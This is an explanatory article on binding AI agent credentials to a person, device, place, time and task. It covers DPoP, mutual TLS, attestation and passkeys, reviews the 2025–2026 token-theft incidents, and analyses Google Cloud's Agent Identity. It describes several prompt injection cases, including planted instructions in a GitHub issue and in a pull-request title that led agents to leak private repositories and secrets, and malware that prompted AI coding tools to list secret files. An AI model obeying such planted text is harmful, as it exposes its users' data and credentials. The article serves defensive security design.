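# Binding AI agent credentials to a person, device, place, time and task

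## How credentials work, and what it means to bind one

A credential is data that a person or program presents to a service to show that it is allowed to do something. Passwords, API keys and the tokens that keep a user logged in are all credentials. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step and calls outside services to carry it out. It needs credentials for almost everything useful it does, from reading a mailbox to paying a bill. Most of these credentials work for anyone who has a copy. Binding a credential means making the service also require evidence of a particular person's approval, a particular machine, a place, a time or a task, so that a copy alone is not enough.

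Suppose a manager at an online shop approves one batch of customer refunds. An agent is to pay them from a server in Frankfurt between 14:00 and 14:30. The agent sends requests to a payment service, which has to decide for each request whether to pay.

### Bearer tokens

OAuth 2.0 is the usual framework for lending a program limited access to someone else's account. To issue the refunds under OAuth 2.0, the agent's runtime would get an access token from an authorization server and attach it to every request it sends to the payment service. The runtime is the software that runs the agent and carries its requests, as distinct from the language model itself. The payment service is the relying party, which means it receives the credential and decides whether to allow the action. It either checks the token itself or queries the authorization server about it.

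An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds a copy. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways tokens have leaked, including Heartbleed and a Cloudflare parser bug, both of which exposed the memory of web servers. The paper also describes a weakness in the design. A client has to give its token to every service it calls, so a counterfeit or compromised service can use that token elsewhere. An authorization server can prevent this by naming the intended recipient in the token, but many deployments have found that too cumbersome.

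Agents make the problem worse, and *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design paper on credentials for agents, gives three reasons. Agents read untrusted text as part of their work, and that text can contain instructions. They start subprocesses that their own safeguards do not observe. They also act at machine speed, with no human checking each step. Bearer secrets are still the norm. The paper cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, in which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. Thieves repeatedly exploited this reliance on bearer secrets in 2025 and 2026.

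A token normally carries an expiry time, after which services must refuse it. This limits the damage a thief can do but doesn't prevent it. If the refund token expires at 14:30, a thief who copies it at 14:05 has twenty-five minutes to use it, which is ample time for a script.

### Keys, signatures, hashes and certificates

The owner of a credential can avoid this problem by using a secret that never has to be sent. Software can generate two matching numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature over some data, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data. If someone changes one digit of a signed refund amount, the check fails.

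A service can check that a caller holds a certain private key by having the caller sign fresh data. If the data were not fresh, an eavesdropper could record an old signature and send it again. Often the service supplies a nonce, a random value used once, for the caller to sign. A signature over fresh data that shows control of a private key without revealing it is called a proof of possession. A bound token is one that the service accepts only with such a proof.

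Keys and certificates are long, so protocols usually refer to them by their hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a short string of fixed length, which for SHA-256 is 43 characters in the encoding OAuth uses. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody has a practical way to find a second input that gives that string, so a key's hash works as its fingerprint.

A public key does not identify its owner, so a certificate authority can sign a certificate stating that the key belongs to a named party between two dates. A higher authority may certify that authority's own key, and so on up to an authority whose key the checking party has stored in advance. If a private key leaks before its certificate expires, the authority can revoke the certificate. The authorities, certificates and revocation services together make up a public key infrastructure (PKI). Anyone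 can also make a self-signed certificate, but it shows only that its maker holds the matching private key.

### Mutual TLS: the proof is in the connection

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. Normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the client presents one as well, and signs part of the opening handshake with the matching private key. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, standardized a way to tie a token to that certificate. For the refunds it would go like this:

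1. The runtime opens a mutual TLS connection to the authorization server and requests a token.
2. The authorization server hashes the client's certificate, writes the hash into the token in a field named "cnf" (for confirmation) and signs the token.
3. The runtime opens a mutual TLS connection to the payment service, with the same certificate, and sends the token over it.
4. The payment service takes the certificate from its own TLS software, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the token. If the two differ, it refuses the request.

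The contents of the token, with a certificate hash borrowed from Campbell and colleagues' own example, might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com",
  "sub": "manager@example.com",
  "aud": "https://pay.example.com",
  "nbf": 1796130000,
  "exp": 1796131800,
  "cnf": {
    "x5t#S256": "bwcK0esc3ACC3DB2Y5_lESsXE8o9ltc05O89jdN-dg2"
  }
}
```

The first three fields name the issuer, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, and the intended recipient. "nbf" (not before) and "exp" (expiry) count seconds from the start of 1970, and here they stand for 14:00 and 14:30 in Frankfurt on 1 December 2026. A thief who copies the token can read all of this, including the hash, and can also obtain the certificate, which is not secret. But the thief doesn't have the private key, so the handshake fails.

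Campbell and colleagues let the payment service accept a certificate without checking the chain of authorities behind it. The service uses the certificate only as a wrapper for a key, so a self-signed one will do. The chain matters earlier if the authorization server uses the certificate to identify the client making the request.

The method creates some practical problems. Because the hash covers the whole certificate, renewing the certificate makes existing tokens useless, and the runtime has to fetch new ones. The payment service must also decide during the TLS handshake whether to request a client certificate, before it has seen any token. Many large services end the TLS connection at a load balancer, which then passes the request to the application. Campbell and colleagues do not specify how the balancer should pass on the certificate, and an intruder who can forge that internal message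 can get around the binding.

### DPoP: the proof is in the request

Web browsers tend to respond to a request for a client certificate by opening an intrusive selection window, which is one reason mutual TLS never suited applications that run inside them. DPoP, which Fett and colleagues standardized, needs only ordinary encryption from the TLS layer. The runtime generates a key pair and attaches a signed statement containing the public key, called the DPoP proof, to its token request. The authorization server checks the signature, hashes the public key and puts the hash in the token's "cnf" field, this time under the name "jkt".

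From then on every request needs a new proof. For one refund, sent at 14:05, the signed part would look roughly like this (the random values and the hash are only illustrative):

```
{
  "jti": "e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://pay.example.com/refunds",
  "iat": 1796130300,
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2Z3DZ53EsNrWBb0xWXoaNy59IiKCAqksmQEo",
  "nonce": "eyJ7S_zG.eyJH0-Z.HX4w-7v"
}
```

"jti" is a unique identifier for this proof. "htm" and "htu" are the HTTP method and the web address of the request, "iat" is the time of signing, and "ath" is the hash of the access token. The payment service supplies the nonce, if it uses one.

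Fett and colleagues prescribe twelve checks. Several concern form. The request must have no more than one proof, and the proof must have the right type, all its fields, a proper signature algorithm and no private key. The payment service then verifies the signature, compares the method and address in the proof with the request's, and checks the nonce and the time. Last, it confirms that "ath" matches the token and that the public key in the proof matches the hash in the token's "cnf" field. Without that last comparison, a thief could sign a proof with their own key.

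A thief who captures both the token and a proof could still try to send them again. Servers must therefore accept each proof only for a limited time, preferably seconds or minutes, and they can also keep a list of the proof identifiers they have already seen. This list is hard to maintain when several machines serve the same address but don't share memory.

The nonce deals with a subtler trick. Whoever controls the client chooses the time of signing, and can sign proofs today that carry next week's date. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and carries them to another machine, out of reach of the bank's audit controls. The proofs then show only that someone once had access to the key. If the server insists on an unpredictable value of its own, proofs prepared in advance fail. (DPoP stretches the word "nonce" a little: the client may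 reuse the value until the server sends a new one, and the identifier in each proof does the once-only work.)

For payments, the most important limit is that the signature covers the method and address of the request but not the body, where the amount and payee would normally be. The proof above would be valid for a refund of €40 or €40,000. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep DPoP simple, and they rely on TLS to protect it in transit. The standard allows deployments to add other signed fields but does not define any for this purpose.

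### Attestation: where the key is and what runs beside it

Mutual TLS and DPoP show that the caller holds a private key, but not where the key is kept. If the key is in an ordinary file, a thief can copy the file along with the token, and the binding gives little protection. Attestation can show where the key is kept. It is a signed statement by hardware or a platform about a key, a machine or the software running on it.

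*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) introduced the names that most later work uses for the parties in remote attestation. The attester, here the server in Frankfurt, produces signed evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against expected values and issues a result. The relying party applies its own policy to that result. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches to the verifier for the key that signed the evidence.

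The result can reach the payment service in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a result back and shows it to the payment service, as a traveller shows a passport. In the background-check model, the server gives the evidence to the payment service, which forwards it to the verifier, as an employer checks a reference. The passport model lets the server reuse one result with many services, but that result may be out of date.

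Evidence needs a nonce or a trusted timestamp for the same reason that a DPoP proof does. But a nonce shows only that the machine signed recently. The measurements it signed may date from the last restart, and the machine's state can change a moment after it signs. A genuine machine may also not be the right one. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a company may want to allow only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. The refund server therefore needs its own identity as well as a clean report.

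Two kinds of hardware produce most of this evidence. A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a security chip that holds keys and signs reports of what software the machine started. The chip does not inspect anything itself, so another component has to feed it the measurements. During start-up each piece of software hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the chip, which combines it with what is already in a register:

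new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ new hash)

The sign ‖ means joining the two strings end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on everything that started and the order in which it started. When a verifier sends a nonce, the TPM signs the register values together with the nonce. It can also sign a statement about one of its own keys that lets a verifier confirm the key cannot leave the chip.

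A TEE (trusted execution environment) is a processor-isolated area whose code can be measured and attested. Examples are AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and AWS Nitro Enclaves. The platform hashes the code it loads into the area and signs a report containing that hash and a short field that the code can set to any value. If the code generates a key pair and puts the hash of the public key in the field, the report links the key to that exact code. A TPM protects the key but doesn't isolate the agent's software from everything else on the machine. A TEE can isolate the software too, which is why Ganesan ranks it higher.

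### Passkeys: how a person signs

A server can sign for itself all day, but the manager's approval has to come from the manager. The most widespread tool for this is the passkey, a key pair for one website, used after the person unlocks the device that holds it. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the current web standard for passkeys, describes the exchange. At registration an authenticator, which may be a phone, a laptop or a USB key, creates the pair and gives the website the public key. Later the website sends a random challenge. The browser packs the challenge together with the website's address into a record and hashes it. The authenticator checks that it has a key for that website, waits for the person to consent with a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN, and computes

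signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(browser's record))

The authenticator data is at least 37 bytes long: 32 bytes for a hash of the website's identifier, one for flags and four for a counter. One flag records that someone was present, and another that the device verified who they were. If the counter does not increase between two signatures, someone may have cloned the authenticator. Because the browser supplies the website's address, a person fooled by a fake website still cannot sign for the real one.

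A passkey may not be tied to a single device. W3C distinguishes single-device passkeys from those that the owner can back up and sync to other devices, and a website can check a flag to see which kind it has. The authenticator receives only a hash, so it can't interpret what it signs. If the challenge represents a batch of refunds, the manager has to rely on whatever screen displayed the batch to know what is being approved.

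### Five things to bind to

The refund credential could be bound to the person who approved it, the device that uses it, the place, the time and the task. The mechanisms so far cover some of these much better than others.

| Bound to | In the refund example | What the mechanisms above provide |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The manager who approved the batch | A passkey signature can carry the approval; the "sub" field merely names an account |
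| Device | The server that runs the agent | A private key in its TPM or TEE, with attestation that the key is there |
| Place | Frankfurt | Nothing; a TPM's signature is as valid in Oslo as in Frankfurt |
| Time | 14:00 to 14:30 | "nbf" and "exp" in the token |
| Task | This batch and no other payment | DPoP covers the method and address but not the amount or the payee |

Binding a credential to a time is mostly easy, as long as the payment service uses its own clock. Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no trustworthy internal clock, so checking on the agent's side whether it is past 14:30 is unreliable.

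### Four attackers

How much a binding protects depends on the attacker. The simplest case is an outsider who has copied a token, perhaps from a log file. Mutual TLS and DPoP both stop this attacker if the payment service performs the check. A service that does not support DPoP will probably ignore the "cnf" field and accept the token as a bearer token. The DPoP standard (Fett et al.) forbids this for services that support both kinds of token, but the rule cannot apply to software written before the standard.

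Malware on the same machine is harder to defend against. For example, a poisoned software package might run on the Frankfurt server with the same privileges as the agent. If the private key is in a file, the malware can send it to the attacker, who can then use it from anywhere. If the key is in a TPM, the malware cannot take it but can have the chip sign. Fett and colleagues note that hostile code in the client can produce fresh proofs for as long as the client is online, and that the attacker can use them from another computer. The code may also be able to start a new authorization in the background and bind the resulting token to a key the attacker owns, so that the token still works after the server goes offline. Hardware keys still help, because they limit many thefts to the duration of the infection.

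The next attack, called prompt injection, does not require access to a key. A customer writes in the comment field of a refund request that the agent should also pay a second sum to another account, and the agent treats this as an instruction. The runtime then signs a valid request from the right machine in the right city at 14:10, and all twelve DPoP checks pass. Attestation does not help either, because the agent's code has not changed. To refuse the payment, a person or system has to compare it with what the manager approved, so only a binding to the task or a person's fresh approval of this payment helps.

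The last kind of attacker controls the issuer or the hardware. The operator of the authorization server can issue a token for any key, and a certificate authority can certify the wrong party. Someone who obtains a manufacturer's attestation keys, or tampers with their installation at the factory, can forge evidence of a machine that does not exist. Someone who can edit the verifier's expected values does not need to forge evidence. Designers often leave this attacker out. Ganesan's threat model, for instance, covers misleading text and malware with ordinary user privileges, but excludes a compromised identity provider, physical attacks on the secure hardware, and anyone with administrator rights on the developer's machine.

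## The credential thefts of 2025 and 2026

Well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve outsiders with copied tokens, malware on the same machine, and misleading text. Some attackers took the credential and used it elsewhere, while others used it on the machine where it belonged, which is much harder for a service to detect.

### Tokens held by a chat agent's supplier

Drift is an AI chat agent that Salesloft sells to businesses. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections. These tokens included refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a thief used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. The thief exported large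 volumes of records and then searched them for more credentials, such as AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

The requests came from outside Drift. Larsen and colleagues published twenty network addresses that the thief had used. Eighteen were exits of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the other two belonged to the hosting companies DigitalOcean and AWS. Salesforce accepted the tokens anyway. If it had also required a signature from a key in Drift's hardware, the stolen tokens would have failed. A list of permitted addresses would also have stopped them if Drift called from a fixed set. Short-lived access tokens would have helped less, because a thief with a refresh token may be able to get new ones. The thefts ended only after Salesloft and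 Salesforce revoked every Drift token on 20 August.

### Secrets on developers' machines

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects, with about six million installs a week from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx on npm that stayed up for four hours. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account for the Nx team, explains how the attackers gained the ability to publish. Nx kept its code on GitHub, where automated workflows test and release software. One workflow checked the titles of proposed changes, which outsiders could submit. The attackers put shell commands in a title, the workflow ran them, and the attackers gained a GitHub token with write access. They used it to start the release workflow with a script of their own, which read the npm publishing token and sent it to them.

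The attackers then published from outside Nx's release pipeline. A token bound to a key on the release machine would have blocked that, but the attackers' script had already run on that machine and could have published from there. Only a person's approval of each release would have blocked both routes. Nx has since stopped using stored npm tokens and now requires a person to confirm each release with a second authentication factor.

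When installed, the malicious packages ran a script that collected GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, API keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Developers kept these in ordinary files and in environment variables, which are named values the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Any program running under the same user account can usually read both. The script also prompted AI coding tools on the machine to list files likely to contain secrets. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, found that the tools had written the list on only 95 of the 366 machines where the malware tried this, and that some tools had refused. Wiz's *s1ngularity*, another analysis of the attack, reported hundreds of successes.

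The script uploaded what it stole to public GitHub repositories, where other attackers could read it. GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories, and about half of the secrets still worked. It counts each repository as one machine, so the usual figure of 1,079 machines is approximate. On 28 August the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, probably using only GitHub's programming interface. Those repositories exposed another 82,901 secrets. If GitHub had required a signature from a key that could not leave the developer's machine, the attackers could not have used the tokens from their own computers.

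One victim's case shows how far a single token can lead. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* follows an attacker from a developer's stolen GitHub token to full administrator rights on the victim's AWS account in under 72 hours:

1. The Nx malware took the token from the developer's computer, and the thieves used it to enter the company's GitHub environment.
2. Two days later the attacker ran a tool that plants malicious workflows to extract secrets, and obtained the credentials of a GitHub service account.
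3. With that account, the attacker had AWS issue temporary tokens. AWS had a standing arrangement to trust the company's GitHub workflows.
4. The role behind those tokens could create other roles, so the attacker created one with administrator rights.

The attacker then copied stored files and shut down production servers and databases. Binding the first token to the developer's computer would have stopped the attacker at step 1. By step 3, binding that token would have been too late because AWS was issuing new, valid tokens through a legitimate channel. A narrower role that could update existing systems but not create administrators would have helped at that stage.

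### The Shai-Hulud worm

Shai-Hulud is a worm, or self-spreading program, that first appeared on npm in September 2025. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, counted more than 500 infected packages. The worm searched each machine for GitHub tokens and cloud keys, logged in to npm as the developer whose machine it had infected, and published infected versions of that developer's packages. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that it took npm tokens from npm's own configuration files. A second wave in November reached 796 packages with over 20 million weekly downloads, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). GitGuardian (2026) analysed data from 6,943 machines hit in that wave, 59% of them build servers, and found 33,185 unique secrets.

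Trigger.dev, a software company, published an unusually detailed log of what a thief did with one engineer's credentials. The engineer, who was in Germany, installed an infected package on the evening of 24 November. About two hours later, someone with the engineer's GitHub access began using servers in the United States to copy the company's repositories, and an hour after that was also copying them from India. The thief made 669 copies in all. The next morning, the thief fetched code from the United States while the engineer was at work in Germany. After seventeen hours, the thief began overwriting code, and colleagues noticed within about five minutes.

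Binding the credentials to the laptop would have stopped their use from America and India, unless the thief kept malware on the laptop and had it sign requests there. A location check would also have caught this thief, but not one who rented a server in Germany.

The investigation turned up a second risk. The laptop's trash folder held the private key of an app that could read and write customers' code on GitHub. The key was an ordinary file, so the worm could have copied it. Trigger.dev found no sign that anyone had used it and replaced it. (Someone who steals an issuer's signing key can do more damage still, by forging tokens for other people.)

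The worm could spread without leaving the infected machine, where a device-bound token would still have worked. According to Trigger.dev, it tested any npm token it found, downloaded the packages that the token's owner maintained, added itself and published them again. Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* describes such a case at the software company Postman. A build server installed an infected package while it had access to an npm token, and within fifteen minutes the worm had published three infected versions of each of 17 packages. Those packages lacked a setting that requires a second factor and refuses tokens. Requiring a person to approve each release would have stopped the worm, wherever it ran.

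After these attacks, Postman, Nx and Trigger.dev all moved to npm's trusted publishing, which ties the right to publish a package to a specific workflow and a short period. The project stores no npm token. Instead, each time its release workflow runs, GitHub issues a short-lived signed token that identifies the workflow, and npm checks that this workflow may publish the package.

In May 2026 attackers got around this at TanStack, a widely used family of JavaScript libraries. They submitted a change from outside the project and used it to plant files in the cache that GitHub keeps between workflow runs. Their code later ran during a genuine release and read GitHub's token from the build machine's memory. Debian's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) records that they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes, under TanStack's legitimate identity and without changing the release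 workflow. Requiring a signature with each use of the token would not reliably have helped, because code on the build machine might have been able to request signatures too.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, ran the malicious code within minutes of its release. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the company replaced the credentials it knew had leaked but missed one. Sixty hours after the leak, a thief used that credential to get in, copied all the company's repositories and demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. A credential that expired after a day, and that the thief could not renew, would have been useless by then. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) reports that other tokens stolen in May were reused weeks later, apparently by different groups. People often fail to revoke leaked secrets. When GitGuardian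 retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

### Where agent tools keep their secrets

Agents often depend on credentials stored in the same exposed places. An agent usually reaches an outside service through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a small program that holds the service's credential and makes the calls. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that most of these servers receive long-term keys through environment variables or command-line arguments, often from a configuration file that the AI application manages. The official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab worked this way at the time.

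Ganesan's figures of 53% for static keys and 8.5% for OAuth come from a survey by the security company Astrix. Skverer (2025) also reports in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* that 88% of servers need credentials and that 79% of the servers' API keys arrive through environment variables.

These percentages are rough. Skverer used a language model to analyze the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories, not their code, and about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server. The model could not identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers. Of the servers with an identifiable credential, about six in seven used a static one, so the true share may well be higher than the headline figure.

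GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of which still worked. Popular setup guides often recommend putting the key directly in the file. Among the working secrets, Google API keys were the most common at 19.2%, followed by PostgreSQL connection strings at 14%. The survey covers only public files, so it omits the many that stay on laptops, where the Nx malware and Shai-Hulud searched for secrets.

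Moving the secrets out of these files is only a partial fix. Astrix released a tool that fetches the key from a secure vault when the MCP server starts and passes it to the server as an environment variable. A program that can read the server's environment can still copy the key and use it anywhere. Skverer acknowledges that the tool does not change how much access a key gives or how long it lasts.

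### Rightful credentials misused

Ganesan, who proposes passkey-signed limits on agents as a remedy, briefly describes the GitHub MCP case of 2025, in which nobody stole the credential. A user had given an agent a GitHub token that covered every repository the user could reach. Someone posted an issue, a note typically used to report bugs, in a public repository and hid instructions for the agent in an apparently ordinary request. The agent read the issue and followed the instructions, opening the user's private repositories and publishing their contents in a public pull request.

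As in the refund example, the token never left its rightful holder, so binding it to a device, a place or a time would not have helped. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak, because the agent could not have read the private ones. Some tasks need access to both, however, and for those GitHub or a person would have to check what the agent was about to publish.

Misuse can also lead to theft. In a 2026 case that Ganesan calls "Comment and Control", a crafted pull-request title took over several coding agents on build servers, and the agents leaked the secrets they could access. Binding those secrets to the servers would have made the leaked copies useless, but it would not have stopped the agents from following the instructions in the title.

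An outsider may be able to use credentials without stealing them or misleading an agent. In hundreds of cloud environments, Wiz found MCP servers that accepted requests from anyone on the internet and used their own stored credentials to answer them. More than a third returned real data, including, in one case, a named person's retirement-account balance.

A service can refuse someone using a stolen credential by also requiring something the owner has and the thief lacks, such as a key locked in a particular machine. This does not work when the rightful holder misuses the credential, because the holder has everything the service would require. The service can then refuse only if it can check that the request goes beyond what the owner agreed to.

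## Google Cloud's Agent Identity: a token that works only in the agent's own runtime

Most of the thieves of 2025 and 2026 used stolen tokens on their own computers. Google Cloud designed Agent Identity to prevent this for agents that run on its servers. Each agent gets its own name, certificate and tokens, and by default Google's services reject a token unless the sender proves it holds the matching private key. The feature covers agents hosted on Agent Runtime, Gemini Enterprise and Cloud Run.

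Suppose the online shop runs its refund agent on Agent Runtime in Google's Frankfurt region. The agent reads refund requests from Cloud Storage, Google's file store, and pays the refunds through an outside payment service.

### The agent's name

Programs on Google Cloud have usually identified themselves with a service account, which is an account for software. Several programs can share one, but then the logs don't show which program acted, and each program has all the permissions that any of them needs. Developers can also create long-lived keys for service accounts, and thieves can copy those keys.

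Agent Identity instead uses SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone), an open standard for naming running programs, or workloads, and giving them credentials. A SPIFFE ID looks like a web address, with a trust domain that identifies the authority vouching for the name, followed by a path that identifies the workload. According to Google's guidance for its client libraries, the matching credential is an ordinary X.509 certificate that contains the SPIFFE ID. A service that trusts the domain's certificate authority can check the name much as a browser checks a website's.

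Following the example that Google Cloud gives, the refund agent's name might be this, split over three lines:

```
spiffe://agents.global.org-123456789012.system.id.goog/
  resources/aiplatform/projects/9876543210/
  locations/europe-west3/reasoningEngines/refund-agent
```

The trust domain contains the shop's organization number, and the path is the address of the resource that hosts the agent. "europe-west3" is the Frankfurt region. A service that relies on the region to establish the agent's location is trusting Google to report it correctly.

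The agent's name belongs to the resource that hosts it, whatever code runs there. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that an administrator can create the resource and its identity and set the permissions before adding the agent's code. The certificate therefore doesn't show which code is running, unlike a report from a trusted execution environment. Anyone allowed to update the code can run different code under the refund agent's name.

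### From deployment to a file request

Without a gateway in between, the process has four steps:

1. A developer deploys the agent with a setting that requests an agent identity. Google Cloud assigns the SPIFFE ID and issues an X.509 certificate for it. The certificate is valid for 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically.
2. An administrator gives that identity permission to read the refund files, through Google's permission system, IAM.
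3. When the agent needs a file, Google's client library requests an access token from the metadata server, a local service that supplies credentials to programs on Google's machines. The library sends a SHA-256 hash of the certificate with the request, and the metadata server returns a token bound to that certificate.
4. The library opens a mutual TLS connection to Cloud Storage with the certificate and sends the token over it. A default policy, part of a Google service called Context-Aware Access, requires the two to match. If someone sends the token from outside the agent's runtime, the request fails with error 401 and the message "Context-Aware Access requirements are not met".

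Google's token is essentially the certificate-bound token that Campbell and colleagues standardized, except that Google manages both the certificates and the checks. According to Google Cloud's *Token types*, the token lasts an hour by default, or less if the certificate is about to expire. Nobody can revoke it early, so an administrator who needs to cut off a compromised agent sooner has to deny the agent access through IAM.

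### Why a gateway needs a second binding

Google's Agent Gateway, currently in preview, lets a company control all its agents' traffic in one place. The gateway checks each agent's requests against the company's access rules and forwards the ones it allows.

To do this, the gateway has to terminate the agent's mutual TLS connection and use a second connection to Cloud Storage. The agent's signature in the TLS handshake is valid only for the first connection, and the gateway can't sign for the second because it doesn't have the agent's private key. Cloud Storage would receive the refund agent's token over the gateway's connection, with no evidence that the agent had sent it.

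Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* describes the solution, which is to use DPoP beyond the gateway, because a DPoP proof travels with the request. In standard DPoP the client signs the proofs, but in Google's version the platform does:

1. At deployment, Google creates a key pair in an "agent identity pool", which manages the keys for a set of agents. Agent Identity generates an authorization proof with the private key and puts it, encrypted, in the agent's token.
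2. The agent connects to the gateway by mutual TLS. Context-Aware Access checks the connection and the token, and the gateway checks that IAM allows the agent to use the resource.
3. The gateway has another Google service, Identity-Aware Proxy, generate a resource proof, and passes this proof to Cloud Storage.
4. Context-Aware Access checks that the same private key in the pool produced both proofs. If it did, the request goes through.

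The comparison serves the same purpose as the key hash in an ordinary DPoP token, because it ties the request to a key that Google chose when it issued the token. A thief who copied the token beyond the gateway could not produce the resource proof.

Google Cloud writes that this check confirms "that the caller possesses the associated private key". The caller here is the gateway, and the key belongs to the platform, so the proof shows that Google's platform approved the request for this agent's token. Only the mutual TLS connection shows that the request came from someone with the agent's own key, and Cloud Storage relies on the gateway to check that connection properly. An intruder who controlled the gateway might be able to send requests that no agent had made.

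This adds little risk for calls to Google's own services, since the customer already trusts Google to run them. It would matter more to an outside company that wanted evidence from the agent itself. An advantage of keeping the DPoP key in the pool is that malware in the agent's container has no copy of it to steal.

### Can a stolen token be replayed?

Google Cloud states that under the default policy, certificate-bound tokens "cannot be replayed outside their trusted runtime environment". This is correct for an outsider who has only the token. For example, someone who found the refund agent's token in a log file and tried to use it would get the 401 error.

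That claim does not hold for malware inside the container, at least on Cloud Run. Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents* shows developers how to make a mutual TLS call manually, using commands that read the certificate and its private key from two ordinary files. A malicious package with the agent's privileges could read the same files. A thief who had those files and the token could then connect from another computer and pass the certificate check until the token expired. Malware that stayed in the container could keep sending out new tokens. The binding would not block the thief's computer, though the network perimeter controls that Google also sells might.

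Google's guidance for client libraries describes a safer arrangement. A separate program, the Secure Session Agent, manages the key, and the client can use the key only through that program. As with a key in a TPM, malware could use the key but not copy it.

Malware might not need the key, because binding is optional when a program requests a token. On Cloud Run, a request with no certificate attached to the metadata server also returns an access token. Google's services may refuse such a token under the default policy, but it is hard to judge how reliably they do so because of the way customers switch the protection off.

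A customer can opt out of bound tokens by setting the environment variable GOOGLE_API_PREVENT_AGENT_TOKEN_SHARING_FOR_GCP_SERVICES to false. Google Cloud offers this for agents that have to share tokens and strongly discourages it otherwise. In the Python library that Google (2025) publishes, the variable only makes the library stop requesting bound tokens. The platform may also read the variable and relax the policy for that agent. If it doesn't, the opt-out works only because Google's services accept unbound tokens from any agent, so malware could request one.

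The library also makes it easy to switch the protection off just to get a broken deployment working. If the certificate doesn't appear within about thirty seconds, the library stops with an error message that includes instructions for falling back to unbound tokens by setting the variable to false. A developer may well do that and never change it back.

The same code may have a simpler gap. The library requests a bound token only if it recognizes the certificate's trust domain. For a project outside any organization, it looks for a domain containing "proj-" and the project number, but Google Cloud's documentation gives the form as "project-". If the documentation is right, this version of the library would request unbound tokens for those agents without any error.

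Calls between agents also have weaker protection. When one agent on Cloud Run calls another, it sends an identity token, which is unbound by default. Each token names the service that should receive it, so a thief could use it only with that service. Google's Python library requests bound tokens when it finds a certificate.

A misled agent still passes every check, so only its permissions can limit the damage. Google Cloud lets administrators set a "principal access boundary", which limits the resources an agent can reach regardless of its other permissions. The shop could use one to keep the agent out of its payroll records, but it would not stop the agent from misusing the refund files it needs for its work.

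The design has no defence against an attacker who controls the issuer. Google assigns the names, issues the certificates and tokens, holds the DPoP keys and enforces the policy. Anyone who took over those systems could create an agent that passes all the checks.

### Outside services and the credential vault

Google's binding doesn't cover the refund agent's most dangerous credential, the one for the payment service. That service is outside Google Cloud and may accept only an API key.

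For such services, Google Cloud provides the Agent Identity auth manager, a vault that stores API keys, OAuth client secrets and the OAuth tokens that users have granted. It can also store plain passwords, although Google advises against using them. The agent authenticates to the vault with its SPIFFE identity and retrieves the credential it needs. Administrators can see which agent used a user's access and revoke that access.

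This keeps the payment key out of the agent's files. But as with Astrix's vault tool, malware can still copy the key once the agent has retrieved it.

Google partly protects credentials that belong to users. When a customer combines Agent Identity with Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, the auth manager encrypts these credentials and the gateway decrypts them. The agent never has the raw credential, so a prompt injection could not make the agent reveal it. But the agent could still send a harmful request, and the gateway would attach the credential.

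### The IETF's framework for agents

Google's design closely resembles a general framework for agents that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is considering. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft, describes this framework, called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). The draft treats an agent as another workload that needs an identifier and credentials, and it relies on existing standards such as SPIFFE and OAuth.

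According to API Evangelist's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a summary of the draft, each agent has exactly one identifier, which may be a SPIFFE ID. The agent gets short-lived credentials based on attestation evidence, then proves its identity either through mutual TLS or by sending signed data with each request. Signed requests would suit a gateway, because it could pass the agent's own signature through to the final service. With Google's gateway, the platform signs instead of the agent.

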